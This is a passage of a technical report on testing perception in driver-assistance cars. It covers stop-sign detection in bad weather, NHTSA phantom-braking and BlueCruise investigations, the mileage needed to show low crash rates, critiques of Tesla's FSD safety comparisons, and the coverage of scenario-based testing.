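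| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, extreme rain and fog, tree partly hides the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Low sun and dense fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so in all these cases it would reach the sign before braking or just as braking began. In the four scenarios that include the ambulance, it seems to account for most of the reduction in detection distance, since bad weather shortened that distance by only a metre or two. Across the whole first set, Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low sun or darkness had the largest effects among the weather settings.

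The averages also fluctuated. On the rainy night, the score rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later. A braking system that responded directly to such a score might start to brake and then stop braking. Tracking would smooth out part of the fluctuation, as would the memory for signs in some commercial cars.

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a standing person, with a human in control, and analysed only the camera images. At 10 mph the average passed 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph it was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. All five networks agreed during that failure, so a monitor that checked for disagreement between them would not have raised an alarm. As with errors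 shared between frames, the networks' errors are not independent, because all five were trained on the same pictures.

The study has clear limits as evidence about cars on sale. It tests research networks on one class of object, with two real drives, and its results are mostly case studies with no overall pass rate. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather and produces no motion blur, and that the real drives support the simulation only qualitatively.

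The criterion is also too lenient in two respects. It keeps the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres even in heavy rain, where the study's formula would give about twice that distance for wet asphalt. The formula also implies a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, which is hard braking, although the study describes the stop as comfortable. A driver who brakes gently after a warning would need the warning much earlier.

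### One planner and one speed

A consequence-based score depends on assumptions about the rest of the car. A detector that confirms a stop sign at 20 metres on a dry road passes the NIST criterion at 25 mph, where the stopping distance is 19.8 metres, but fails it at 30 mph. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) similarly argues that planner-based scores may vary drastically when the tester switches to another planner. A learned planner adds further variation because its behaviour depends on the drives in its training set. The paper proposes a measure that considers the position of objects relative to the car but needs no planner.

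There is also evidence that ordinary detection scores correlate with driving performance more strongly than their critics suggest. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors' scores on recorded data with the performance of a complete driving system using each detector. A planner-based error, the average distance between planned positions, had correlations of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Scores based on mAP had higher correlations, and nuScenes's composite score did better than standard mAP. The paper therefore advises against relying on planner-based measures alone. Its results come from a single planner, as it acknowledges, so another planner might favour different scores.

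These correlations are compatible with the changes in rank that Ceccarelli and Montecchi found. A detector that is much better overall is normally also better at detecting the objects that matter, so AP separates good detectors from poor ones. It is less useful for choosing between two good detectors, or for deciding whether either is good enough to use in a car.

The objection also applies to ordinary recall, which is based on the assumption that all objects are equally important. That assumption is wrong for every planner and every speed. A tester can also show how much the results depend on speed and road conditions by recording the distance at which the system confirmed each object, then calculating the share of encounters that would have been in time at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, on dry and wet roads. For planner-based measures, the tester can repeat the comparison with several planners and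 see whether the ranking of the detectors holds. Similarly, Ceccarelli and Montecchi would derive their limits for distance and time from the intended use of the car.

### Phantom braking

False detections also vary in their consequences. A falsely detected road sign on the dashboard display is a minor nuisance, but a false obstacle on a motorway can make the car brake unnecessarily, which drivers call phantom braking.

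On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The investigation covered braking while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, but not automatic emergency braking. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). By then the agency had 1,182 complaints of its own and 25,731 reports from Tesla, for a total of 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, for 695,000 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

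These figures amount to almost four incidents per 100 cars, but they do not give a false-braking rate per kilometre. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) pointed out that NHTSA does not verify owners' complaints, and the agency observed that complaints rose and fell with recalls and media coverage. Owners' reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates of February and March 2022 may explain much of this fall, though some owners may have stopped reporting.

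The record also does not establish what the cars had detected. Some of Tesla's data matched its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which would suggest the loss of a second sensor as a possible cause, along with the choice of threshold. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

False braking can cause crashes and injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, which covers 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars, lists only 475 incidents, but these include three reported crashes and eight injuries, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm.

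A manufacturer can reduce phantom braking by raising the detection threshold or by ignoring certain detections, but either may cause the system to miss some real obstacles. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) reports that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more, because the system might falsely detect them at long distances. High speed makes this problem worse because the system must decide whether to brake while the object is still far away and hard to identify. At 70 mph, the NIST study's formula gives a dry stopping distance of about 99 metres.

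Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night in early 2024, killing three people. Both were travelling at over 70 mph with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 function, switched on. NHTSA concluded that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and in darkness appeared to be factors. It also found a pattern of reports in which the cruise control did not react to a stopped or slow vehicle and the driver had to brake hard. The cars might still not have braked in time without the 62 mph rule, since darkness may have limited detection and the separate emergency-braking function did not brake either.

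A simple calculation shows how the right threshold depends on the driver. Let *F* be the cost of one false braking, *M* the cost of one miss and *p* the probability that the detected object is real. Braking is the better choice if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so the threshold should be

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss that ends in a crash is 999 times as bad as a false braking, the car should brake for any object with at least a 0.1% probability of being real. If the driver catches 99 of every 100 misses, a miss is on average only about 10 times as bad as a false braking, and the threshold rises to about 9%. An engineer who counts on an attentive driver can therefore justify many more misses for a smoother ride. If the driver stops paying attention, the 9% threshold is about 90 times too high.

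The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found that the drivers' overreliance on the driver-assistance system contributed to both Ford crashes. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, and the attention-monitoring system failed to distinguish drivers looking at the road from drivers looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road.

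## Failure rates estimated from miles driven

The most direct way to estimate how often a car's errors lead to a crash on ordinary roads is to count crashes and divide by the distance driven. Scores on recorded images don't measure this. For serious crashes, the estimate requires an enormous distance, and for driver assistance it depends on the driver as much as on the perception system.

### The required distance

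Suppose failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. A car then has *rm* failures on average in *m* miles, and the probability that it has none is e^(−*rm*). A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* needs a distance that a car failing at rate *r* would complete without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rm*) to 0.05 gives

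*m* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

which is the rule of three with miles in place of encounters.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates such distances for fully autonomous cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The method also works for driver assistance if the benchmark suits the roads where people use it.

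| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than this, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

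The second row follows from the random variation in any count. After *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. The third row assumes a car that really is 20% safer than human drivers. Power is the probability that the test detects this improvement. Five billion miles would give a power of only 50%. Detecting a 5% improvement with 80% power would take 215 billion miles.

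The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they allow no deaths. A car twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. A tester who wants to allow for one death has to plan on about 435 million miles from the start. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that extending the test after a failure is not good enough, because it gives an unacceptable car another chance to pass by luck. Starting the test again has the same effect. A car at the benchmark rate has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

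The test fleets of 2016 could not feasibly drive these distances. By 2026, Tesla drivers were averaging more than 20 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised), according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). At that pace, a fleet covers 275 million miles in two weeks and 8.8 billion in about 14 months. A driver-assistance fleet of this size drives enough miles, but those miles may not satisfy the formula's assumptions.

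### Four assumptions

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but it still works when the rate varies with driving conditions, as long as the mix of conditions stays the same. Suppose a system fails once in 10 million clear miles and once in 100,000 foggy miles. Overall, it fails once in 3.4 million miles if 2% of the miles are foggy, but once in about 920,000 if 10% are.

The test roads have to resemble the roads on which people will use the system. This is hard because test drivers may work in one sunny region and customers choose when to switch a function on. If no test car drove in fog, the failure rate in fog could be almost anything, however many miles the fleet covered.

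Failures are not independent when one cause produces many of them. For example, an unusual bridge might trigger false braking in every passing car. If failures come in clusters of ten on average, the clusters are ten times rarer than the failures, and a failure-free test needs ten times the distance it would if failures were independent. Deaths also cluster, because one crash can kill several people.

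Manufacturers often change a car's software through over-the-air updates, which the car downloads wirelessly. An update can replace the perception network overnight, so the miles driven before it were driven with a different system. Fortune (2025) reported that, in data Tesla drivers collected themselves, FSD's 12.5 versions averaged 85 highway miles per critical intervention and version 13.2 averaged 724. If a fleet had driven half its miles on each, the combined figure would be 152, which is not accurate for either. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the drivers who contributed data were volunteers.

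Strictly, the mileage count restarts at zero with every update, even a minor one, because engineers cannot tell from the size of a change how much it will affect behaviour. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a small network to drive in a toy simulator. They removed 92% of its weights and retrained it until it again passed all five driving tests. When they stored its numbers at a lower precision, it failed tests that required it to stop and drive on again, even though errors in its individual outputs could remain within tolerance. The same reduction in precision did not harm the full-sized network. The networks chose speed and steering but did no perception, so the experiment only illustrates the risk.

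Developers can count some of the miles driven with earlier software by replaying the recorded sensor data through the new version. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice and accept it when only the software has changed and the developers have validated the replay. A new camera, or the same camera in a new position, requires new driving. Replay also cannot show how the driver would have reacted to the new version.

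### Driver and system in one number

A crash rate in supervised driving measures the system and the driver together, because the driver corrects most of the system's failures. One crash in 5 million miles could mean that the system fails dangerously every 5,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 in 1,000 of those failures, or that it fails dangerously every 500,000 miles and the driver corrects nine in ten.

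Counts of interventions help separate the driver's contribution from the system's, though only roughly. Fortune (2025) reported a crowd-sourced figure of one critical disengagement in about 340 miles of city and highway driving for FSD version 13.2.9. Tesla reported one major collision in 2.9 million miles (Villpress, *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*). If one in 100 of the disengagements prevented a major collision, the system without a driver would have one about every 34,000 miles, or about 85 times as often as Tesla reported. The two figures may cover different versions and roads, and nobody knows what share of disengagements actually prevents a major collision.

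Drivers can also cause crashes by intervening. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised), and the car's data indicated that the driver took manual action before the crash. Whether such a crash counts against the system depends partly on how recently the system must have been active. Villpress reports that Tesla counts a collision if FSD was active within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its investigation of reduced visibility. A longer limit includes more crashes that followed a failed handover, but also more that the driver alone caused.

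### Tesla's published comparisons

Tesla's claims for 2025 and 2026 show how much a comparison depends on definitions. According to Villpress, a major collision is one that deploys an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. Under this definition alone, a collision that injures a pedestrian might not count as major. NHTSA's definition in its letter to Tesla is much broader, covering any impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death, as well as crashes to which a Tesla contributed without touching anything. Human crash rates are also uncertain because some crashes go unreported. Allowing for these raises Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles.

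The comparison group has an even larger effect. Drive Tesla Canada reported a major collision about every 660,000 miles for American drivers overall, every 855,000 miles for Teslas driven manually without active safety features such as emergency braking, and every 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with these features. By these figures, Teslas with active safety features have less than a third of the average collision rate even without FSD.

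In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an independent critique of the figures from November 2025, Koopman points out that the cars in Tesla's US average are more than 12 years old. He concludes that none of the headline claims, including "7x fewer minor collisions", withstands scrutiny. The drivers probably differ too, since young drivers crash more often and few own a new Tesla.

Part of the benchmark also comes from Tesla's own cars. Tesla estimated the US average for minor collisions by multiplying the national rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its manually driven fleet. It justifies this by citing the fleet's size: over three million cars, in every state, driving over 30 billion miles a year. A fleet of that size gives a precise ratio for Teslas, but the ratio for older cars of other makes could differ. The claim about minor collisions therefore does not independently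 confirm the claim about major ones.

A more like-for-like comparison gives a smaller advantage. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence on FSD (Supervised), compares driving with FSD to manual driving in Teslas with active safety. Major collisions were less frequent with FSD on every type of road. EVWire gives the reductions as 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on arterial roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets. This is the most useful of Tesla's comparisons, because the cars are similar and the drivers probably are too.

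The comparison can still be biased because drivers choose when to use FSD. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one major collision per 5 million miles in easy conditions and one per million in hard ones. If 90% of FSD miles but only 50% of manual miles are easy, FSD will appear to have 53% fewer collisions per mile. Separating the results by road type removes some of this bias, but drivers can also take over in bad weather or heavy traffic on any type of road. A better analysis would also match the miles by weather, time of day and driver.

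Tesla made a similar comparison for five EU countries, covering 10 April to 26 July 2026. zecar explains that the comparison counts both kinds of driving only from the date each country approved FSD, and advises caution until a third party has checked the data. Using the same countries and period is an improvement, but drivers' choices about when to use FSD can still skew the results, and a few months of driving may contain few major collisions.

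Tesla's dashboard also reports that its engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. The formula for zero failures applies directly to this result and supports a rate below one in about 265,000 miles. The result is very weak evidence about major collisions, because a fleet with the US average rate would have a 30% chance of having none over the same distance.

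Robotaxis are not driver assistance, but their crash data show how much a comparison with human drivers can depend on the benchmark. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. That is about four times the average driver's rate if we use Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. It is more than eight times the average driver's rate if we use one every 500,000 miles, a figure Fortune attributes to NHTSA. With only 14 crashes, the robotaxis' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000.

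### The fleet-mileage argument

Another argument for Tesla's system relies on mileage without counting failures. According to this argument, the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so it must have met any rare scenario many times, and the system must have learned to handle it. That pace is about 206 million miles a day, or 75 billion a year.

Most of those miles cannot have been driven with FSD, because drivers covered 20 million miles a day with it in early 2026, about a tenth of the total. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives 28.8 million a day for May. Only 38% of the FSD miles up to then were on city streets. Tesla may collect useful recordings when FSD is off, or run new software in the background to compare its decisions with the driver's. Such miles can show what the software would have detected, but they do not test how the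 car would have driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot, Navigate on Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. Outsiders need this breakdown to calculate a failure rate for any of these modes.

The distinction matters most for very rare events. If a scenario occurs once in 10 billion miles, a fleet driving 206 million miles a day would encounter it seven or eight times a year. A fleet driving 20 million miles a day would have a 48% chance of not encountering it in a year.

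The system learns from a scenario it encounters only if the car or driver detects the error, the car sends a recording, engineers label it correctly, and the retrained network can handle the next case, which will look different. If the system missed a stop sign and the driver braked as usual, there may be no sign of an error. Suppose the cars detect one such event in ten and engineers use half of the recordings. Seven or eight encounters a year would then yield less than one training example.

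Electrek objects to Elon Musk's estimate that unsupervised driving needs 10 billion miles of data. Unusual cases are almost endless, and good human drivers handle situations they have never met. The system's ability to generalise may therefore matter more than how many cases the fleet has encountered.

Using miles for training also conflicts with using them as evidence of safety. Each time engineers retrain the network, the new version has no driving record yet. The fleet-mileage argument is right that a large fleet has a good chance of finding rare failures. To show that the system now handles them, Tesla would need to publish failure rates for specific scenarios before and after retraining, measured on encounters that it kept out of training.

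### Splitting a rare event into parts

Testers can sometimes reduce the distance by measuring events that are more frequent than crashes. Betschinske and colleagues, in work that the car-parts supplier Continental funded, reviewed ten ways to reduce it, with automatic emergency braking as their example. One hazard is that the car brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind. An example in ISO 21448 requires such false braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. This is cautious, because most false braking harms nobody. A tester can allow for that with

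acceptable rate of false braking = acceptable rate of collisions / share of false brakings that lead to a collision

Suppose another car is following closely in one in ten false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in one in 20 of those cases. One false braking in 200 then leads to a collision, so the acceptable rate of false braking is 200 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test can be 1/200 as long. This reduction depends on both estimates. If the system brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic, another car will be close behind much more often than one time in ten.

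A tester can also split the failure itself:

misses per kilometre = signs per kilometre × probability of missing a sign

If there is one stop sign every 3 kilometres, showing that the system misses at most one sign per 3,000 kilometres takes 9,000 kilometres of ordinary driving without a miss. That distance contains 3,000 signs, which is also the number of encounters needed to show a miss rate of at most 0.1%. Splitting the failure rate into signs per kilometre and misses per sign therefore reduces the driving needed only if the tester can encounter signs more often, for instance on a route with a stop sign at every corner, and can show that those signs are as hard to detect as ordinary ones. If the number of signs per kilometre is also an estimate, its uncertainty has to be included. Multiplying two upper bounds that each have 97.5% confidence gives a bound with at least 95% confidence.

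Collision rates can also be estimated from near misses. Åsljung and colleagues, whose work the review covers, extrapolated from how close cars came to colliding in ordinary traffic. Their estimates were consistent with accident statistics and required much less driving, but depended heavily on the measure of closeness they chose. The easiest way to reduce the required distance is to accept a lower confidence level. An example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which requires 37% of the distance needed for 95%, but Betschinske and colleagues regard an unjustified reduction in confidence as a serious threat to validity.

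They concluded that none of the ten approaches is both generally accepted and fully worked out, and that none can completely replace road testing. They acknowledge that their ratings of the approaches are subjective, but the gaps they identify are specific. For example, they found no published case in which anyone used especially demanding test routes to justify a calculated reduction in test distance.

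### Evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the miles driven. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same 275 million miles as before. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates close to zero and gives about 176 million. The difference of 99 million miles comes only from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first prior until there is a standard, generally accepted method for including other knowledge in the prior.

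The prior can also include real evidence. If an earlier model covered 200 million miles without a death, and the new one is at least as safe, the new one needs only 75 million more. It is hard to show that the new model is at least as safe, or to decide how much the earlier miles should count if it may not be. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list in December 2025, describes a Bayesian reworking of Kalra and Paddock's problem and defends it as more realistic, since nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some initial confidence. But strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

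Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use Bayesian updating to keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dusk. With a neutral prior, the estimated recall after *r* detections and *s* misses is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

and the remaining uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). If the software is 80% sure that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. An overall estimate then weights each combination by how often it occurs. In a simulation with eight combinations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 trials.

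Herd and colleagues then tested a YOLOv12 detector on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The results for people included:

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
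| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks extremely precise, but it doesn't show recall in fog. With only 22 people in fog, recall there could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, and the range should be wider if several of them appear in the same image. Even so, the whole range is well below 65%. More images from clear days would narrow the overall estimate but not improve the one for fog, so a table like this helps testers decide where to drive next.

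The method needs a lot of data when there are many conditions. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and a test fleet would rarely or never encounter most of them. The method also gives old and new evidence equal weight, so after a software update it can produce a high-confidence estimate that reflects the old version. The counts are of people in single images, including distant people, and do not show how often a car would miss a pedestrian throughout an encounter.

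### Sensors that fail together

Testing redundant sensors separately can reduce the amount of testing far more than any of these methods. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects an obstacle, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million encounters. Showing that joint rate directly would take 3 million encounters without a joint miss, but showing a rate of one in 1,000 for a single sensor takes only 3,000 encounters without a miss.

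However, some conditions are hard for both sensors. Suppose 0.5% of encounters occur in heavy spray, where each sensor misses 10% of obstacles, and each misses 0.05% the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses about one obstacle in 1,000 overall, but both miss about one in 20,000. This is 50 times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates, and almost all of the joint misses happen in spray.

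Berk and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues review, allow for such dependence with a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of a miss varies from one encounter to the next. For two sensors, the model gives

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the miss rate of each sensor and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 0.001, a correlation of 0.05 produces the one joint miss in 20,000 of the spray example. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the rate of joint misses. A tester could not detect such a small correlation in 3,000 encounters, because each sensor would miss only about three obstacles. Ruling out a larger one by observation would take about 1.5 million encounters without a joint miss, so most of the saving disappears unless engineers have good physical reasons to expect independence.

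The case for independence is stronger for a camera and a radar than for two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen. Software can also make separate sensors dependent, for example if the car ignores radar reports of stationary objects until the camera confirms them. Betschinske and colleagues therefore want testers to analyse whether the channels are independent with full knowledge of the system's internal design, which outside testers seldom have. They add that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable, so in most cases the method can shorten testing for only some parts of the system.

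## Scenario coverage

Test drivers on public roads can't control which situations they encounter, and they may never encounter the rare ones. In scenario testing, the tester chooses the situations in advance and recreates them on a track or in a simulator. The result is usually the share of scenarios the system passed, such as 95 out of 100. To estimate reliability from that share, the tester also needs to know how often the chosen situations occur on real roads and how the system performs in other situations.

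### A pedestrian at dusk, at three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail for scenarios. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values, and may also specify how likely the values are and how they depend on each other. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter.

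As a functional scenario, the crossing might read: "At dusk, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and crosses a town street in front of a car with automatic emergency braking." The other two levels might look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–60 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Distance at which the pedestrian comes into view | 10–60 m | 30 m |
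| Walking speed | 3–8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Light on the road | 3–400 lux | 10 lux |
| Share of light that the clothing reflects | 3–60% | 5% |
| Headlights | off, low beam, high beam | low beam |
| Road surface | dry, wet | dry |

Only a concrete scenario can be turned into a test, and the tester still has to specify the expected behaviour. In this scenario, the car should stop before it reaches the pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Braking from 45 km/h at 8 metres per second squared takes about 10 metres. That leaves 20 metres, or 1.6 seconds, for the system to detect the pedestrian and build up brake pressure.

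Each step in translating a verbal description of the operating domain into parameters loses some detail. For example, a range in lux describes how dark a street is at dusk, but not the glare of oncoming headlights or the reflections of shop windows on a wet road. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, identifies such mismatches between description and parameters as a major source of gaps in specifications.

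Even the term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios with fixed attributes from scenarios with fixed trajectories. A fixed walking speed does not determine whether the pedestrian hesitates halfway, whereas a trajectory gives the pedestrian's position at every moment. But even a trajectory does not specify everything a camera records, such as the pedestrian's clothing and the background. Two laboratories could therefore run the same concrete scenario and present the network with quite different images.

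### Building the list

Crash records are one source of scenarios. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) turned the four most frequent types of single-party crash on Austrian motorways between 2009 and 2018 into four test scenarios. NHTSA's list of about 50 functional scenarios also comes from an analysis of what happened just before crashes. Such lists concentrate on situations that have led to harm, mostly to human drivers. A shadow under a bridge that makes a camera system brake may never have troubled a human, so it would not appear in older crash records.

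Recorded driving adds ordinary situations and shows how often they occur. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, converted recordings to a common format, assigned their events to logical scenarios, and used the resulting parameter ranges to choose tests to run in simulators, on tracks and on roads. According to Zlocki (2019), its database could combine field trials, test drives and crash data, and could supply logical scenarios with the distribution of each parameter. The project also divided the contents of a scenario into six layers: the road, its signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, the environment, and digital information such as maps. *scenario.center* (2024) credits PEGASUS with popularising scenario databases but notes that the project's descriptions cover only motorways. Later databases either lacked urban scenarios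 or could not describe all scenarios of one type with a single set of parameters.

Experts can also derive scenarios by analysing what could go wrong. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), does this for automated driving on motorways by combining risk factors from perception (such as reflected light), traffic (such as a car cutting in) and vehicle control (such as strong wind). Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, explain that the traffic part produces 24 scenarios, one for each combination of three kinds of road section (main roadway, merge zone, departure zone), two actions by the test car (keep its lane or change it) and four actions by another vehicle (cut in, cut out, speed up, slow down). They also wrote the scenarios as formulas so that software can search recordings for them.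 They had to add the condition that each scenario starts safely, because most of the formulas otherwise matched some recordings trivially.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) suggests that field data may cover the range of scenarios more broadly, crash data may be better for provoking failures, and expert knowledge may be better for finding cases too rare to show up in recordings.

Many of these lists are weak on perception because they describe how road users move but not what they look like, which also affects a trained network's success. ISO 34502 considers the physical limits of sensors but leaves a machine-learning algorithm's limits in classifying what it detects to a separate analysis of the system. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), from the French transport ministry, leaves stopping at a stop sign out of one of its scenario families because the rule is simple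 and unambiguous. Detecting the sign can still be difficult, for example when it is behind a parked ambulance.

### Ten factors with five values each

Suppose a tester describes the dusk crossing by ten factors and allows five values for each. The number of concrete scenarios is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At ten minutes per run, a track team working day and night would need about 186 years to complete the roughly 9.8 million runs in the grid. A finer grid would take far longer, and a coarse one leaves gaps between the tested scenarios. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than the ones it contained.

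Pairwise testing drastically reduces the number of tests, because it requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of every other factor. If each factor has five values, any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values. Each test covers only one of those pairs, so at least 25 tests are needed. Ten factors need somewhat more, because 25 tests can cover every pair for at most six factors of this size, but 50 tests are more than enough.

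Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software, where a single value or a pair of values causes most bugs, but it may miss failures that need three values at once. For example, a system might miss pedestrians only when they wear dark clothes, the road is wet and a car with bright headlights is approaching. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 combinations of three values. Each test contains 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 40%, and covering them all would take at least 125 tests. For combinations of four values, 50 tests cover at most 8%.

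Perception systems could plausibly fail in this way, since darkness, the headlight beam and the pedestrian's movement all affected the results of Hsu's track tests.

Pairwise testing can also overlook a failure at a value between the five chosen ones, and it does not deliberately vary factors left off the list. Running each test only once can miss an intermittent failure. If the system misses the pedestrian in one run out of five, it has an 80% chance of passing.

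### Coverage, exposure and reliability

A claim of 98% coverage can mean 98% of the scenarios on a list or 98% of the encounters that drivers have on real roads. Neither figure is the probability that the system works, and these figures can differ widely. In a hypothetical test, a tester runs several hundred versions of each of 100 listed pedestrian scenarios and counts a scenario as failed if the system misses the pedestrian even once. The system passes 95 of the 100 scenarios.

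| Kind of encounter | Share of real encounters | Chance of a miss | Misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 scenarios it passed | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| The 5 scenarios it failed | 8% | 1 in 100 | 800 |
| Situations not on the list | 2% | 1 in 200 | 100 |

The tester has run all 100 scenarios on the list, which cover 98% of real encounters with pedestrians. The system passed 95 of the scenarios and detects the pedestrian in 99.91% of encounters. But 99% of its misses happen in the five scenarios it failed or in encounters the list does not cover.

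If the five failed scenarios made up only 0.1% of encounters, and the passed ones made up the difference, the total would fall from 909 misses per million to about 120, but the pass rate would still be 95%. If the engineers brought the five scenarios up to the standard of the others, the pass rate would rise to 100%, but about 110 misses per million would remain, nine-tenths of them in situations not on the list.

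Betschinske and colleagues make a related distinction between the risk in a single scenario, which scenario tests measure, and the average risk on the road. The average also depends on the driver. If drivers also overlook more pedestrians at dusk, the failed scenarios matter even more than they appear to in the table.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise with nothing broken, sorts scenarios into four areas. For pedestrian detection, they might contain:

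| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in daylight, whom the system detects in tests | A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk, whom it misses in tests |
| Unknown | A pedestrian in a carnival costume, whom nobody has tested but the system would detect | A pedestrian half-hidden by a load of branches, whom nobody has tested and the system would miss |

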